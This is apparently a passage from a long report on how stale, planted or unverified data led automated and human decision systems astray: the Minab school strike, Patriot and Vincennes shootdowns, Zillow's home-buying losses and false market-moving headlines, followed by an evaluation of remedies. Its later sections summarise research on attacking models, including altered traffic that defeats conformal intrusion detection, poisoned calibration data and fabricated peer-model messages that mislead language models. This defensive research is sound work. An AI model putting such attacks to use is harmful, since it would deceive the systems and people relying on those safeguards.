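A crew member looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it, and the flight had left 27 minutes late. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner would not normally monitor. Rogers treated the lack of a reply as a reason for suspicion, much as the Patriot's rules did with the Tornado. The Navy estimated that he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

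The equipment may have been inadequate even if it is fair to call this a human error. Correct data are less useful when people under attack have to combine readings from several screens. A display with an arrow for "climbing" might have prevented the mistake without giving the crew any new data.

### Where each case went wrong

| | Minab, 2026 | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
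| Input | Stale label, with a corrective note in an unconnected system | No reply from the aircraft's transponder | Largely correct |
| Software | No published evidence of a malfunction | Rules too broad, so it classified an aircraft as a missile | Tracked the aircraft correctly |
| People | Reviewers accepted the label | Crew accepted the classification and fired | Crew misreported the code and the direction of flight |
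| Time to decide | Days for the final list, years for the database entry | About a minute | Under four minutes |

In Minab, the known failure came at the combination stage, where the analyst's observation never reached the target record. The Tornado's missing signal was a failure at the collection stage, and the computer's output then made it worse. On the Vincennes, the main failure came at the decision stage, after the ship's system had produced largely correct information.

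The three cases therefore point to different and partly conflicting remedies. More scepticism about the computer might have saved the Tornado's crew, while closer attention to the computer's data might have saved the passengers of Flight 655. Neither habit would have been enough to save the school if the reviewers could see only the old label. They needed information from outside the record and the willingness to look for it. A person took part in the decision to fire in all three cases, so requiring human approval is not enough on its own.

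Uneven evidence limits the comparison. Investigators in the two older cases could examine equipment, recordings and surviving crew, and their governments published the findings. Most of what is known about Minab comes from anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry, so the Minab column is the most likely to change.

### Errors that no inquiry examines

Nobody holds an inquiry when a stale record does no harm. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets have changed use since their records were last updated. A few might now be schools or homes, but others might be derelict or used by the military for another purpose. Missiles aimed at a derelict building waste money and may kill nobody. Someone who counted only inquiries might find just one of the 30 errors.

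Timing also affects which errors become known. The missiles hit the Minab school on a Saturday morning, when children were in class. If they had hit at night, the database entry would have been just as wrong, but there might have been few deaths and no inquiry. The number of well-known failures can therefore fall even if the records don't improve.

Other errors may do serious harm that nobody recognises. If a strike kills six men in a building labelled as a barracks, the attackers may count them as soldiers even if they worked for a food wholesaler. Their families may have no way to complain, or may not know which country fired. The damage can even seem to confirm the label, because six dead men in a destroyed "barracks" look like the result of a successful strike.

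In hindsight, the 2019 note looks like an obvious warning, but its significance depends partly on how many similar notes analysts had written. If they had written 20 and most proved important, leaving the notes unconnected to the target database was reckless. But if they had written 20,000, nearly all about new sheds and repainted roofs, the right one would have been much harder to pick out, and connecting the systems would still have been sensible but might not have been enough.

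Even accurate counts can give very different impressions, depending on what they are compared with. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, the Tornado and an American F/A-18. That is about one shootdown per 20,500 coalition sorties, which makes the system look very safe. But Patriot units also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of these 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The first figure is closer to a pilot's risk on any one flight, while the second is more useful to a crew deciding whether to trust an instruction to fire.

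## Case reports from markets: house buying and trading on news

Mistakes in house buying are easier to count than mistaken military strikes, because a company that overpays for a house finds out when it resells the house. Zillow Group, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, started buying and reselling homes through Zillow Offers in 2018 and decided to close the business in November 2021. Zillow's accounts show how much it lost, but the cause is still in dispute. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a lawsuit by Zillow's investors is due for trial in September 2027.

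### How Zillow Offers priced homes

Zillow Offers bought homes for cash, renovated them and tried to resell them quickly for a small profit. The *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises the investors' allegations but doesn't rule on them. It says the offers originally combined an algorithm's price with the judgment of specialist analysts. Zillow then subtracted the estimated cost of repairs.

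Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home, which was roughly the average price of the homes it was selling by the end of 2021. On its November 2021 earnings call, the company said this required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021).

Zillow's published estimates were not very accurate. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65 per cent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 per cent for other homes, or about $10,600 and $29,000 on a $400,000 home. The error is probably smaller for listed homes because an agent who has been inside has already suggested an asking price. Owners who want an instant offer usually haven't listed their homes, so the algorithm's own error on those homes was probably closer to the larger figure. The analysts presumably reduced it, but the filing doesn't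 show by how much.

The estimates drew on past sales, tax assessments, public records, floor area and location, none of which directly shows whether a cellar floods or a roof leaks. Owners had updated 38 million of the 135 million records, but an owner who is about to sell has little reason to report a fault. Zillow could find some faults when it estimated repairs. Its accounts don't separate losses on hidden faults from other losses, so outsiders can't tell how much the missing data cost.

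### Falling behind, then buying too much

House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and Zillow's offers were too low to attract many sellers. The company bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the head of Zillow Offers told a meeting "This is code red" because Zillow was falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor.

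Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter (Michigan Public, 2021), and unrenovated houses piled up. Zillow blamed its own planning and a shortage of labour. The investors allege that contractors also turned jobs down because Zillow had cut their pay and the amount of work on each house. Either way, the delay meant Zillow owned the houses for longer and had to forecast prices further ahead.

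On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also took a $304 million write-down on homes it expected to sell for less than they had cost. That averages about $30,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 homes it then owned.

Zillow expected to write off another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. In its next letter to shareholders, the company reported a charge of only $93 million, because resale prices were higher than expected (Zillow, 2022). Its forecast had been too low this time, after months of overestimates. Zillow still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home it sold that quarter.

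Write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million, less than half of the home-buying division's $881 million loss before tax. The rest included staff, selling, interest and closure costs. The division had also lost $320 million in 2020, so better valuations alone might not have made it profitable.

### Why Zillow lost money

One possible cause is the winner's curse, in which owners mainly accept the offers that are too high. Only about 10 per cent of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, which fits this theory but could also mean that most sellers expected to get more through an agent. If knowledgeable sellers were the only cause, Zillow should also have lost money in the spring, but its homes returned 5.8 per cent before interest in the second quarter and lost 6.2 per cent in the fourth. Rising prices may have hidden the overpayment, however, because a buyer who pays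 4 per cent too much still gains if the market rises 8 per cent before the resale.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed forecasting. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said, as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Forecasting errors could cause large losses even though house prices were still rising that autumn, only more slowly. For example, if Zillow expected prices to grow by 1.5 per cent a month for five months and they grew by 0.5 per cent a month, a $400,000 home would resell for about $21,000 less than forecast.

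An error in the forecast for the whole market affects every offer at once, so buying more homes doesn't average it out. Many more owners also sold to Zillow when the forecast was too high than when it was too low. The company made 63 per cent of its purchases for the first nine months of 2021 in the third quarter, the quarter that led to the big write-down. A buyer can therefore lose money even if its forecasts are right on average over several years, because it buys far more houses when they are too high.

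The investors put most of the blame on management. They allege that under a plan called Project Ketchup, managers added up to 7 per cent to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had set, and that employees warned the company was paying too much. On a $400,000 home, 7 per cent is $28,000, more than the average loss per home in the fourth quarter. But 7 per cent was the maximum, and the average addition isn't public.

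Zillow now agrees with part of this account. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that the company adjusted its prices to keep up with the market, and that these adjustments "began to overshoot the mark" when price growth slowed in the summer of 2021. Zillow says it was trying to make the algorithm more accurate, while the investors suing the company say it was trying to buy more homes. The petition asked the Supreme Court to hear Zillow's appeal on whether the investors could sue as a group. The Court declined on 5 October 2026, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had supported Zillow.

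I think the forecast and the manual additions together best explain when the losses came, and selective sellers made them worse. The decision to grow explains much of the losses' size. If Zillow had written down each of the 1,856 homes it bought in the first quarter by $30,000, the total would have been about $56 million. Zillow's records could separate the causes better, because they should show the algorithm's price for each house, the analysts' changes, any later addition and the resale price. If the prices without additions were close to the resale prices, managers caused most of the overpayment, but if those prices were also too high, the forecast was at fault.

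### Competitors that kept buying

Opendoor, which had been buying homes with the help of algorithms since 2014, bought 15,181 in the third quarter of 2021. It was buying in the same national market as Zillow but took no write-down on Zillow's scale, which is evidence that the market alone did not cause Zillow's losses. Opendoor may have had a better forecast or lowered its offers sooner.

But Opendoor ran into similar trouble a year later. Mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, prices fell in many cities, and the company lost about $1.4 billion over the year. The property company Redfin closed its home-buying business that November. Opendoor and the smaller Offerpad could bear their losses and carried on, but their survival doesn't show that their models could predict a downturn.

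Zillow also had less reason than Opendoor to keep buying homes. Its websites and advertising earned $545 million before tax in 2021, and Barton feared that a much larger home-buying business could put the whole company at risk. Opendoor had no comparable business to fall back on. A company's decision to stop buying homes is therefore a poor measure of how accurately it valued them.

Companies' claims about their software are hard for outsiders to check, and some have also led to lawsuits. A federal judge in Arizona approved a $39 million settlement of a suit over an online home-selling company's statements about its AI pricing algorithm (Mealey's, *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit*, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish that the statements were false.

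### Three false reports that moved share prices

Zillow's errors took months to appear in its accounts. Traders who act on news can make a comparable mistake and reverse it before lunch.

| Report | Defect | Largest move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines bankruptcy, 8 September 2008 | Stale | The parent company's shares fell 76% | Minutes, until the exchange halted trading; still down 11% at the close |
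| Explosions at the White House, 23 April 2013 | Planted | The S&P 500 index fell about 1% | Down in about three minutes, and back within a few more |
| Pause in US tariffs, 7 April 2025 | Unverified | The S&P 500 went from more than 4% down that morning to more than 3% up | Most of the gain disappeared within half an hour |

The United Airlines bankruptcy story was true when a newspaper first published it in 2002. Six years later, a link to it appeared in a list of popular articles on a Florida newspaper's website. The page didn't show the original date, and Google's news service listed the story as new. An employee of an investment research firm then found it in a search and sent a summary to the Bloomberg terminals that many traders use. United's parent company had left bankruptcy in 2006, but airlines were struggling with high fuel prices, so a second bankruptcy was easy to believe.

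Software had lost the story's date, as it did with the port's "fuel store" label, but a person passed the story on to traders. It isn't clear how much of the selling was automatic. Some may have come from stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price falls below a set level and don't depend on reading the news. Although the correction reached everyone quickly, the economists Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Klagge and Emanuel Moench found that the share price was still unusually low three trading sessions later and returned to its normal range only in the sixth.

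In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell, briefly removing about $136 billion from the value of the companies in the S&P 500. Many commentators blamed programs that scan the news for words such as "explosion" and trade without waiting for a person. Such programs existed, and the speed of the fall makes it likely that automated trading contributed. People probably sold too, since the programs can act in well under a second and the fall took minutes, long enough for someone to read a short post and sell.

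The tariff headline started with a Fox News interview in which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, gave a noncommittal answer when asked about a 90-day pause in tariffs. More than an hour later, accounts on X claimed he had said the president was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters sent out a headline citing CNBC. A trader who had seen all three might have counted three confirmations of a claim that had only one source. The White House soon called the report false.

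In this case journalists broadcast the error, so people clearly helped to spread it. Some of the buying was probably automated, but how much can't be determined from price movements alone. American brokers and exchanges now have to report share orders to a central database, so regulators have better evidence than the public about who traded in 2025.

Two days after the false report, President Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent in a day. The traders who had bought on the headline misreporting Hassett's words were right that such news would be worth a great deal to whoever acted on it first.

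There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of a language model misreading a report and moving a whole market. The absence of one is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because trading firms rarely explain their orders and a small loss would attract no attention. The best evidence still comes from tests with planted stories, such as Wang and Saxena's.

### Why traders act before they check

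Trading on a report that might be false can be rational. Suppose a share costs $100, and a headline appears that, if true, would make the share worth $110. The headline has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, the share will go back to $100. The first trader to react can buy at $101, but checking the headline takes five minutes.

Buying at once gains $9 if the headline is true and loses $1 if it is false, for an average gain of $5 a share. If nobody else trades in the meantime, checking first raises the average to $5.40, because the trader still gains $9 when the headline is true and loses nothing when it is false.

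But if rivals buy at once, they will push the price up to about $106, which is what the share is worth while the headline remains uncertain. Once somebody confirms the news, the price jumps to $110 before the careful trader can buy. By waiting, she has avoided a loss of $1 but given up an average gain of $5. The traders as a group would do a little better if everyone checked first, but each of them gains by buying while the others wait.

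This argument holds only if the first trader gets a good price. Someone who buys at $109 gains $1 if the headline is true and loses $9 if it is false, so she should check it before buying. But a trader may not know whether she is first or last, because a headline that looks new to her may already have reached faster firms.

The error can also grow after the first trades. If everyone knew that the headline had a 60 per cent chance of being true, the price would stop at $106, and a denial would bring it down by $6. But some traders see only that the price has jumped and that several outlets are repeating the story. They may treat this as further evidence and push the price to $110, although nobody has learned anything new. A denial would then bring the price down by $10. When the price is falling, stop-loss orders have a similar effect, because each sale can lower the price enough to trigger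 the next.

Trading mistakes partly cancel out when firms make them independently, but not when the firms are all reacting to the same headline. Suppose 100 firms each mistakenly make a $10 million trade. If each firm is independently as likely to buy as to sell, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about $100 million. If they all buy because they have read the same false report, the imbalance is $1 billion. Firms that use the same language model could make matching mistakes even when they read different reports, since they might all misread the same kind of sentence in the same way.

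### How market errors differ from errors in war

The 2013 fall reversed within minutes because the White House could deny the report and traders could buy again, whereas nothing comparable can undo a missile strike. Even with the reversal, a pension fund that sold near the bottom lost money, and whoever bought from it gained. Adding up profits and losses across the market can make the episode look harmless even when it has moved a lot of money from one group to another.

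In markets, people also find out about their own errors. At the end of each quarter, Zillow had to compare what its homes had cost with what it expected to sell them for, and each sale then showed how accurate the estimate was. An army has no equivalent routine for the buildings in its target database, and no one had to compare the Minab school's entry with the building itself.

Losses eventually force some firms to stop, which limits the harm they can do. But losses remove bad models slowly and unreliably, because a firm with enough capital can survive years of poor valuations and a careful one can fail through bad luck. Short-term profit is also a poor guide to a model's quality, as the tests of trading agents showed. Zillow's shareholders lost money and about a quarter of its staff lost their jobs because of its mistakes, which gave the company a strong reason to stop. When an army strikes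 the wrong building, however, the people inside suffer most of the harm, and the army can go on using the same database.

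## Remedies and how well they have been tested

The software in the port example had to return a ranking no matter how weak its evidence was. One remedy is to let it abstain and pass the case to a person.

### Answering only when confident

Usually the model gives each answer a confidence score, and a separate program withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also leaves more cases unanswered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why a buyer needs to know both the error rate and the share of questions answered. Suppose one model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The second gives far more correct answers but also far more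 false ones. These figures don't show which model is better at declining the right questions, because the second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent with its highest confidence scores.

A threshold is only as good as the score behind it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model, on school science questions. One was the average likelihood the model had given to the words of its answer. For the other, the same model checked its own answer. The published rates give these results for 1,000 questions:

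| | Likelihood score | Self-check score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if the model answers 800 | 295 | 217 |
| Questions it can answer with an error rate of 10% | 9 | 463 |

On another set of questions, the self-check reduced the number of wrong answers only from 355 to 316 out of 800. A different likelihood score did better, reducing it to 300. A threshold that works on one subject therefore needs to be tested again on each new subject.

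Developers can also train a model to abstain. Zhang and Wang's team found that this picked out wrong answers no better than setting a threshold on a good confidence score. With either method, the original model would have got about 84 per cent of the unanswered questions wrong. Users can change the threshold, so an army could set a high one for strikes and a lower one for supply orders. By contrast, retraining one of the abstaining models with different rewards hardly changed how often it answered.

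Abstention works best on missing and contradictory data, provided the confidence score falls when the evidence is weak. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first is a poor substitute, since it barely improved the plans in *WARBENCH*. Abstention helps much less with stale records. The good confidence score in that comparison measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. If the only label in the file is an outdated "fuel store", the model may give that answer every time. The port's warehouse had a score of 91 per cent, so it would have passed a threshold of 90 per cent.

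Abstention works less well under a deadline because people have to handle the cases the system declines. If a system declines 200 of 1,000 targets and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks require about 33 hours of staff time. Staff may be tempted to lower the confidence threshold until the system declines only as many targets as they have time to check.

### Conformal prediction

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that an ordinary threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 95 per cent of the time.

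Suppose a cybersecurity team wants to label network connections as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. It takes 300 past connections whose correct labels it knows. For each, it calculates one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a higher number means a worse prediction. It sorts these numbers and takes the 286th lowest, because 95 per cent of 301, rounded up, is 286. If that number is 0.70, the system returns every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If only one label qualifies, the system can act on it. A connection rated 60 per cent "normal" and 35 per cent "password attack" gets both labels, so the system passes it to an analyst.

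The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will return many labels. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics.

Even then, the guarantee is easy to mistake for a limit on the error rate among the answers a system accepts. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose the sets contain the right label in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the system acts only on the 500 cases where the set contains a single label. If all 50 misses are among those 500, a tenth of its actions are wrong. Newer methods control the error rate among accepted answers directly, but they also set their thresholds from past cases.

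### What an opponent does to the guarantee

Intruders have an incentive to make their traffic differ from past traffic. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested the effect of such changes on three public collections of network traffic, with a target of 95 per cent. Li calibrated a language model on normal records, then randomly changed features an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent. Li also tried calibrating on records altered in the same way.

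| Traffic collection | Right label in the set, calibrated on unaltered records | Right label in the set, calibrated on altered records | Labels returned after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% | Usually one |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% | 4.2 out of 5 on average |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% | Several |

Recalibration restored the guarantee, but on CIC-IDS-2018 it did so by keeping more than four in five of the possible labels. An analyst would learn very little from such a long list and would have to investigate almost every connection.

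These changes were random, but a real attacker would look for the ones that work best. In a harder test on CIC-IDS-2018, Li let a simulated attacker try 20 changes to each connection and keep the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. Even with recalibration, the share of sets containing the correct label fell to between 76 and 88 per cent, depending on the model.

Li's most successful defence was to remove every feature the attacker could affect, directly or indirectly. The model then relied on measurements such as the number of packets the other machine sent back. In 180 rounds of attack on the RT-IoT2022 dataset, nothing the attacker did altered the model's inputs, but accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The study is a single-author preprint that tested this defence on only one dataset, and its attacks altered tables of measurements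 rather than real network traffic. The principle still applies elsewhere. A house buyer, for example, might give more weight to the flood map, which the seller can't change, than to the look of the cellar, where the seller can hide damp.

Calibrating on attacked data requires a guess about how strong the attack will be. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that a defender who wants prediction sets to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time can keep the actual rate between, say, 87 and 93 per cent across a range of attack strengths. Preparing for stronger attacks moves that range of strengths up without widening it, so the rate may no longer stay within those limits under the weakest attacks.

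False reports can do similar damage to language models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that sets of answers meant to contain the right one 90 per cent of the time did so only 74 per cent of the time when models read fabricated messages from other models that all gave the same wrong answer. An attacker who targeted only the cases where a model was least sure could do much more harm in those cases while barely changing the overall average that a user would monitor.

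An opponent may also want the system to abstain. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) covers attacks that corrupt the training or calibration data to add labels to a prediction set or remove them. Adding labels sends more cases to people for review, and the delay may help an enemy who needs an hour to move his launchers as much as a wrong answer would.

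### Dates, sources and automatic checks

The most direct remedy for a stale record is to store the date when someone last confirmed it and stop using it a set time after that date. Suppose 2 per cent of sites change use each year. If analysts confirm every entry once in two years and spread the work evenly, about 2 per cent of entries will be wrong at any moment, compared with about a third after 20 years without updates. A database of 10,000 sites would need 5,000 checks a year, enough to occupy about 11 analysts if each check takes half a working day. The army could reduce this work by checking sites that rarely change use, such as runways, less often than rented warehouses.

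The date must record a real check. Staff had reviewed the Minab school's entry several times without correcting it, so a system that counted each review as a confirmation would have shown the entry as up to date. A useful record would also state what the reviewer looked at, for example "satellite image, March 2025" or "database entry only". An enemy who knows the review schedule can still move into a building just after the check.

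Recording where data came from helps when several records repeat an error from the same source. If the port's map had shown that its label came from the target database, the officer would have known that their agreement was not independent confirmation. But the system itself has to record the source, because an opponent can write a false source into a text. For example, Wang and Saxena's fake arrest report fooled a trading agent only when it named a source.

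Automatic validation checks new data against simple rules before the data reach a model. A rule that blocks any large share price fall without confirmation from a second feed would have stopped the false 61 per cent fall in Microsoft in the *TradeTrap* experiment. Such rules work best on typing errors and crude fakes. An opponent who knows the limit can stay inside it, and in *EarthRecord* changes of no more than 20 per cent misled good models. The rules can also do harm in a fast market, where a real crash looks like a faulty feed for the first few seconds.

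Published measurements of how many operational failures these checks prevent are very hard to find, and the literature is mostly proposals. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the Pentagon's AI office, proposes that developers make a documented case that each system is safe enough to use. The evidence would include where the training data came from, and staff would repeat the tests at intervals or after an important change. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes five minimum standards a military system must meet before use, one of them for its data. Both proposals deal mainly with the data used to build and test a model, but a system with excellent training data could still receive a four-year-old label on the day of a strike.

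Comparing a record with an independent source can expose errors that no rule about dates or formats would catch. Livingstone reports that the Minab school had its own website and was active on social media. Neither source depended on the American database. Software could search for such evidence at every proposed target instead of waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. But a second source helps only if the software uses it, and the agents in *EarthRecord* mostly failed to do so. An enemy could also create a website for a school that doesn't exist, so someone should check such evidence with new imagery or a telephone call before anyone removes the target from the list.

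### The re-review function in Maven

Palantir added a similar check to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike. According to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited by the Los Angeles Times, the software re-examines the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule the target out, and for inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

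That account is the only public evidence that the function works. It omits the number of anomalies, whether any was serious enough to remove a target, how many errors the function missed, and how many sound targets it questioned. If the function only compares records inside Maven with one another, it could find a contradiction between two records but not an error they share. It would have found the analyst's 2019 note about Minab only if someone had first connected Maven to the system that held the note.

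Staff could test the function with little effort by planting 50 known errors in a practice target list and counting how many it finds. If it found 40, they could estimate that it catches between about 67 and 89 per cent of similar errors. Some of the planted errors should be ones an enemy might use, such as a recent false report that a commander is in a target building.

The function could make things worse if people rely on it too much. Some staff at US Central Command had already expected Maven to flag stale information before the strike. Now that it sometimes does, they have more reason to skip their own checks. Public figures on how often it catches stale information would help them decide whether that is safe.

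### Reviewers and their workload

In independent review, a second person reaches a judgment from different evidence, ideally before seeing the first person's answer. It is the main human remedy for common-source errors, but nobody appears to have published a field test comparing it with ordinary review of the same targets.

Some experimental evidence supports hiding the machine's answer at first. In the alien-medicine puzzles, people under time pressure agreed with poor advice less often when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. They also took longer, so a commander in a hurry might skip this step.

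Another remedy is to limit how many decisions each reviewer makes. At ten minutes per target, a reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wanted 1,000 targets in a day would need 21 reviewers or a shorter list, and would have to choose between them openly. Albergotti reports that American reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so the commander would need to arrange any extra reviewers in advance.

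The Maven user's "Accept. Accept. Accept.", the hurried reviews that passed the Minab school and the experiments on time pressure all suggest that review becomes a formality when the workload is heavy. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Yet none of this evidence shows how quickly reviewers get worse as their workload rises, so no measurement supports a limit of 48 or any other number. Researchers could measure the decline by giving officers 10, 50 or 200 targets in a shift, with the same number of planted errors in each batch. An enemy can also add to the workload with decoys, and if these double the number of candidate targets, a team of fixed size has half as long to review each one.

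CSET makes five recommendations for military decision-support systems. Commanders should define when, where and under what conditions staff may use a system. Operators should receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should have to pass an examination. Units should regularly certify their use of the system, with performance figures that outside specialists can check. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, who should document system flaws, user mistakes and the harm they cause.

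These recommendations are based on analysis, and no trial has compared units that follow them with units that don't. The best related evidence, the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, can't isolate the effect of training. Training could help most when an operator misreads a confidence score, but it can't help an officer who sees only an outdated label unless it teaches her where else to look.

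Setting conditions in advance has a clearer advantage under a deadline, because the commander can think about the risks before she is short of time. She might allow a system to recommend ships on the open sea as targets, but not buildings in a town. The incident records may be the most valuable of the five, since they would help investigators estimate error rates that armies don't publish, though they would omit errors that nobody noticed.

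### Measuring the whole arrangement

A model can be accurate while the organisation around it fails, as when a correct note never reaches the target database. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, therefore proposes measuring how well people, data and models together fit their environment. Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a poor guide for systems that produce plans or assess an enemy's intentions, because nobody can check those answers beforehand. Plans are also hard to judge afterwards, since one that failed may still have been the best available.

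Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is how well the system shows what is happening. Inferential fit is how well it helps people form and test explanations, such as whether widely spaced vehicles are trying to avoid detection. The third part covers the quality of the resulting decisions and how well the system learns from them. He lists 13 measures, but only some could be computed now.

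| Measure | What it would require | Could staff compute it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of unusual patterns | Detections and the true number of cases | Yes, in tests where the truth is known |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Statistics on past and current inputs | Yes, including during operations |
| Power use and radio emissions | Instruments | Yes |
| Whether information on screen is current | A date of confirmation for each entry | Yes, if the system keeps the dates |
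| Plausibility and coherence of explanations | People to score them | Only as human ratings |
| Quality of decisions | Results, and what the alternatives would have achieved | Partly, and only afterwards |

Pfaff suggests using the F1 score for unusual patterns. It combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In the earlier example, the software finds 60 of 100 tanks and flags 70 other objects, so its score is 2 × 60 / (130 + 100), or 0.52. If it also flags 60 decoys, the score falls to 0.41. The score therefore reflects the effect of deception, but only in an exercise where someone knows which tanks are real. It also gives a missed tank and a false detection equal weight, which is wrong if the object mistaken for a tank is a school bus.

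In war, staff could use statistics that detect unusual inputs, because these don't require knowing the correct answers. They might show that a classifier trained on desert images is now receiving images of snow. However, they would miss a good decoy or an outdated label, because both closely resemble the training data.

Pfaff also adopts Putnoki and Orosz's idea of "cognitive resonance", which they define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This is a seriously flawed measure of safety, because software that recommended the Minab school as a target to reviewers who already believed it was a naval base would have scored well. Pfaff acknowledges that relying on users' experience can reinforce their biases, but the measure would still need a separate check against the facts.

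His emphasis on feedback suggests a more useful test that any army could run. Staff could enter a correction in one database and time how long it takes to reach the target list. For the 2019 note about Minab, the delay would have been more than six years. The monograph includes no trial of its own measures, so it is not known whether a better score means fewer mistakes.

### Ranking the remedies

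The ranking below includes the method described earlier that gives loan applicants no reason to hide data, because it is one of the few remedies tested against opponents who try to exploit the system. All of these opponents were simulated.

| Rank | Remedy | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| | **Tested against an active opponent** | |
| 1 | Rules that remove the reward for withholding data | On four sets of credit records, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the ordinary method's score when nobody withheld anything |
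| 2 | Using only inputs the opponent can't change | The guarantee held in all 180 rounds of attack on one traffic collection, at a cost in accuracy |
| 3 | Conformal prediction recalibrated for attacks | It worked against random changes on three collections but fell short against an attacker who chose his changes |
| | **Not tested against an active opponent** | |
| 4 | Answering only above a confidence threshold | Tests on several models and sets of questions |
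| 5 | Showing advice after the person's own answer | One main experiment with 316 volunteers |
| 6 | Operator training and certification | Indirect comparisons, such as cadets with the public |
| 7 | Maven's re-review function | One unnamed person |
| 8 | Confirmation dates, provenance records, automatic validation, limits per reviewer and Pfaff's measures | Reasoning and proposals |

Thresholds have been tested more than anything else in the table, but those tests provide little evidence of how thresholds perform against an enemy. Their fourth place does not mean they have less evidence behind them than the remedies above, because the two groups address different questions. The table omits ordinary conformal prediction because it failed in Li's tests against altered traffic.

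The simulated opponents were stronger than real ones in some ways and weaker in others. Li's cleverest attacker knew the correct label and could see the model's scores, which few real intruders can do. But it could change only a fixed list of features. The simulated loan applicants could hide facts but not invent them. Real opponents can look for methods the researchers left out.

The lowest-ranked remedies may still work well. Storing a date with each entry takes little work and directly addresses stale records, which a confidence threshold cannot do. An army could measure the benefit by adding dates to a random half of its entries and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each half.
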